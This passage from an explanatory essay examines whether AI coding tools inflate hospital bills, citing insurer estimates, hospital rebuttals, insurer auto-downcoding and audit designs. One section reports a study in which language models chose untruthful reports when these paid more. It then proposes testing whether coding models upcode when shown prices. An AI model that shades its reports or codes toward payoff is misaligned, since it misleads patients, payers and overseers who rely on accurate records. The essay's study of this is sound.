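The link to AI is weaker. According to BCBSA's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, analysts started with hospitals known to use AI from the hospitals' own announcements or a vendor's, then searched nationwide for others with similar billing patterns. In a press release, BCBSA estimates that AI-enabled coding may account for about $663 million of spending on hospital stays and $1.67 billion or more on outpatient care.

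If a hospital counts as AI-like because its coding rose sharply, the estimate will include that rise as an effect of AI even if the hospital only hired more coders. BCBSA also mentions a hospital whose measured complexity rose 6.7 percent after it announced its switch to AI, compared with 0.9 percent elsewhere in the state. That is the right kind of comparison, but it covers only one hospital. The anaemia diagnoses, for which there is some evidence on treatment, added about $22 million, or roughly 3 percent of the inpatient figure.

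The September analysis put the extra inpatient cost at $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. According to *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026), $653 million of this came from secondary diagnoses. Among patients who had major bowel surgery, recorded partial blockages of the intestine rose by 55 percent and excess acid in the body by 33 percent. Anaemia diagnoses also rose without an increase in transfusions. The two analyses cover overlapping periods, so adding $663 million to $942 million could count some of the spending twice.

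BCBSA's staff are more cautious than its headlines. Muoio (2026) reports in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* that Razia Hashmi, BCBSA's head of clinical affairs, acknowledged that some of the increase might be correct coding but thought upcoding was more likely. Luke Chalker, who leads BCBSA's data science, told CNBC that AI seems to be one of several factors that affect coding, according to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026).

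### How hospitals and billing companies replied

The American Hospital Association (AHA) represents hospitals, which lose money if insurers reject or reduce their codes. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the rise in severity to an ageing population, more chronic disease and simpler cases moving out of hospitals. It adds that clinicians, not software, are responsible for the codes, and that many insurers that complain about hospitals have exaggerated their own members' illnesses.

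The AHA cites a 5 percent rise in hospitals' case-mix index between 2019 and 2024 as evidence that patients are sicker. But this index is normally the average payment weight of a hospital's stays, and those weights depend on the recorded diagnoses, so it would also rise if hospitals recorded more complications for the same patients.

The movement of simpler cases out of hospitals is a better explanation. It would raise the average severity of the remaining patients, which could account for part of the general trend. It is less convincing for births, which still mostly happen in hospital, and it doesn't explain why anaemia tripled at some hospitals and hardly changed at others.

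Hospitals' strongest objection concerns the transfusions. In *Payer study* (2026), published by HFMA, an association of hospital finance staff, Shawn Stack points out that doctors often treat anaemia after childbirth with iron or simply monitor it. Cheryl Ericson, a clinical documentation specialist, writes in RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* that coding rules let a hospital report a secondary diagnosis if it required evaluation, tests or extra monitoring, even without treatment. Ericson concedes that some hospitals probably report this kind of anaemia too often and that some consultants have stretched the definition.

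The lack of a transfusion suggests that the patient cost less to treat than the typical patient on whom the insurer based its price, but it doesn't make the diagnosis false. As in Medicare Advantage, a correct diagnosis can still lead to an overpayment. Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, told CNBC that many of the new diagnoses are legitimate but that some make no difference to the patient's care.

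Companies that sell billing software say it corrects years of incomplete records, and they blame the billing system for rising costs, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026). They may be right about both, but they also earn more if hospitals believe the software finds missing revenue. In a March letter to the government, the AHA (2026) asked for vendor testing to reduce the risk that coding tools hallucinate.

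### Insurers that lower the level themselves

Some insurers have stopped relying on the doctor's choice of level. In October 2025, Cigna began automatically lowering many claims for level 4 and 5 visits by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one, according to Dai and colleagues. The insurer is an external classifier, but it saves money whenever it chooses a lower level. The AHA complains that insurers often lower claims without reading the medical record and then reverse many of the reductions on appeal.

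A doctor has little financial reason to appeal a wrong reduction if the appeal costs more than it is likely to recover. Oakes gives the example of a visit that used to cost $100 and now costs $130 at a higher level. Suppose an insurer wrongly lowers the level of such a visit, and an appeal costs $25 in staff time and succeeds 80 percent of the time. Appealing would recover $24 on average, for a net loss of $1, so the doctor doesn't appeal and the insurer keeps the $30.

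Automatic reductions can also reward exaggeration. A doctor who expects the insurer to take off one level can get the correct payment for a level 4 visit by billing it as level 5. Billing it honestly would bring in only the level 3 payment. Because Cigna makes an exception for well-documented visits, doctors also have more reason to buy a scribe. Dai and colleagues warn that insurers may eventually lower their basic rates for everyone, which would leave practices without scribes worse off than before.

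Two parties with opposite incentives therefore won't necessarily settle on the right category. The result may depend on which side has better software and can afford more appeals, and both are investing. PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* reports that the insurer UnitedHealth expects AI to save it nearly $1 billion in 2026, and that the hospital company HCA expects to save about $400 million, partly by automating its billing.

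For the coding agent, the equivalent would be a grader that earns points for every error it marks "serious". It would catch the deleted customer records, but it would also earn points for marking the misspelt menu as serious. An external classifier should not earn points for either answer.

### Would a model change the code if it knew the price?

No published experiment seems to have given a language model a patient's chart, told it what each diagnosis pays and measured whether its codes change. Simulations can't show whether a language model would upcode if they build in that behaviour. In *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026), for example, simulated hospitals choose codes with a formula that adds the extra payment and subtracts the expected penalty and an ethical cost, so they upcode when the formula makes it worthwhile.

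In the closest experiment, from *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, models chose from a list of truthful and untruthful reports about which factors influenced a decision. When the list gave each report's expected payoff, the models almost always picked the report with the highest one, whether the audit rule rewarded hiding the factors or disclosing them truthfully. When they had only a description of the audit rule and had to work out the payoffs themselves, they chose the truthful report much less often, even when it had the highest expected payoff.

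This suggests that including a price list in a coding tool's prompt could greatly affect the codes it assigns. But choosing from a list of options with payoffs is an artificial task, and a model might behave differently when given a real chart and told to code accurately.

Researchers could cheaply test whether payment affects a model's coding by giving it the same charts with no prices, with the real prices, and with the prices of mild and severe diagnoses swapped. If the model recorded more mild diagnoses after the swap, the patients' health couldn't explain the change. Repeating the test with commercial coding software would show whether its settings already favour diagnoses that pay more.

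### Telling truer records from inflated ones

As with the 1988 reform, bills alone can't settle the dispute. Suppose 80 of every 1,000 women who give birth in a hospital really have anaemia, and a new coding tool doubles the number of recorded cases from 40 to 80:

| | Recorded | True | False | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 40 | 36 | 4 | 44 |
| After, if records became truer | 80 | 76 | 4 | 4 |
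| After, if records became inflated | 80 | 36 | 44 | 44 |

Reviewers would have to examine a random sample of all patients, including those without the diagnosis, to tell the last two rows apart. If they reviewed only recorded cases, they would find the false ones but miss those the hospital had failed to record. The reviewers shouldn't know which patients' records the tool helped write, and they shouldn't work for insurers or hospitals. They would also need to agree on a definition of each diagnosis beforehand, because an insurer that expects a transfusion and a hospital that accepts monitoring will disagree about whether the same woman has the diagnosis.

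The evidence should come from something the tool didn't write. For anaemia, that could be the blood test and the measured blood loss. For office visits, it could be the scribe's recording, which is made before anyone chooses a billing level. Trilliant Health suggests checking claims against these recordings, and Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare the recordings with the signed notes.

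Hospitals could also compare the diagnoses that raise the payment with those that don't. According to Ericson, only about a quarter of the more than 73,000 diagnosis codes count as complications that can raise it. A tool that only makes records more complete should add both kinds of code. If it adds only codes that raise the payment, someone has probably set it up to increase revenue, although those codes could all be accurate.

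Finally, early access to the tool should be assigned at random. UCSF let its physicians choose when to start using a scribe. A health system that can't introduce a tool everywhere at once could randomize the order, then compare the reviewers' findings between departments that have the tool and those still waiting. If some of its insurers pay more for severe diagnoses and others pay a fixed sum, it could also check whether the tool adds more false diagnoses to the records of patients whose insurers pay more for severe ones.
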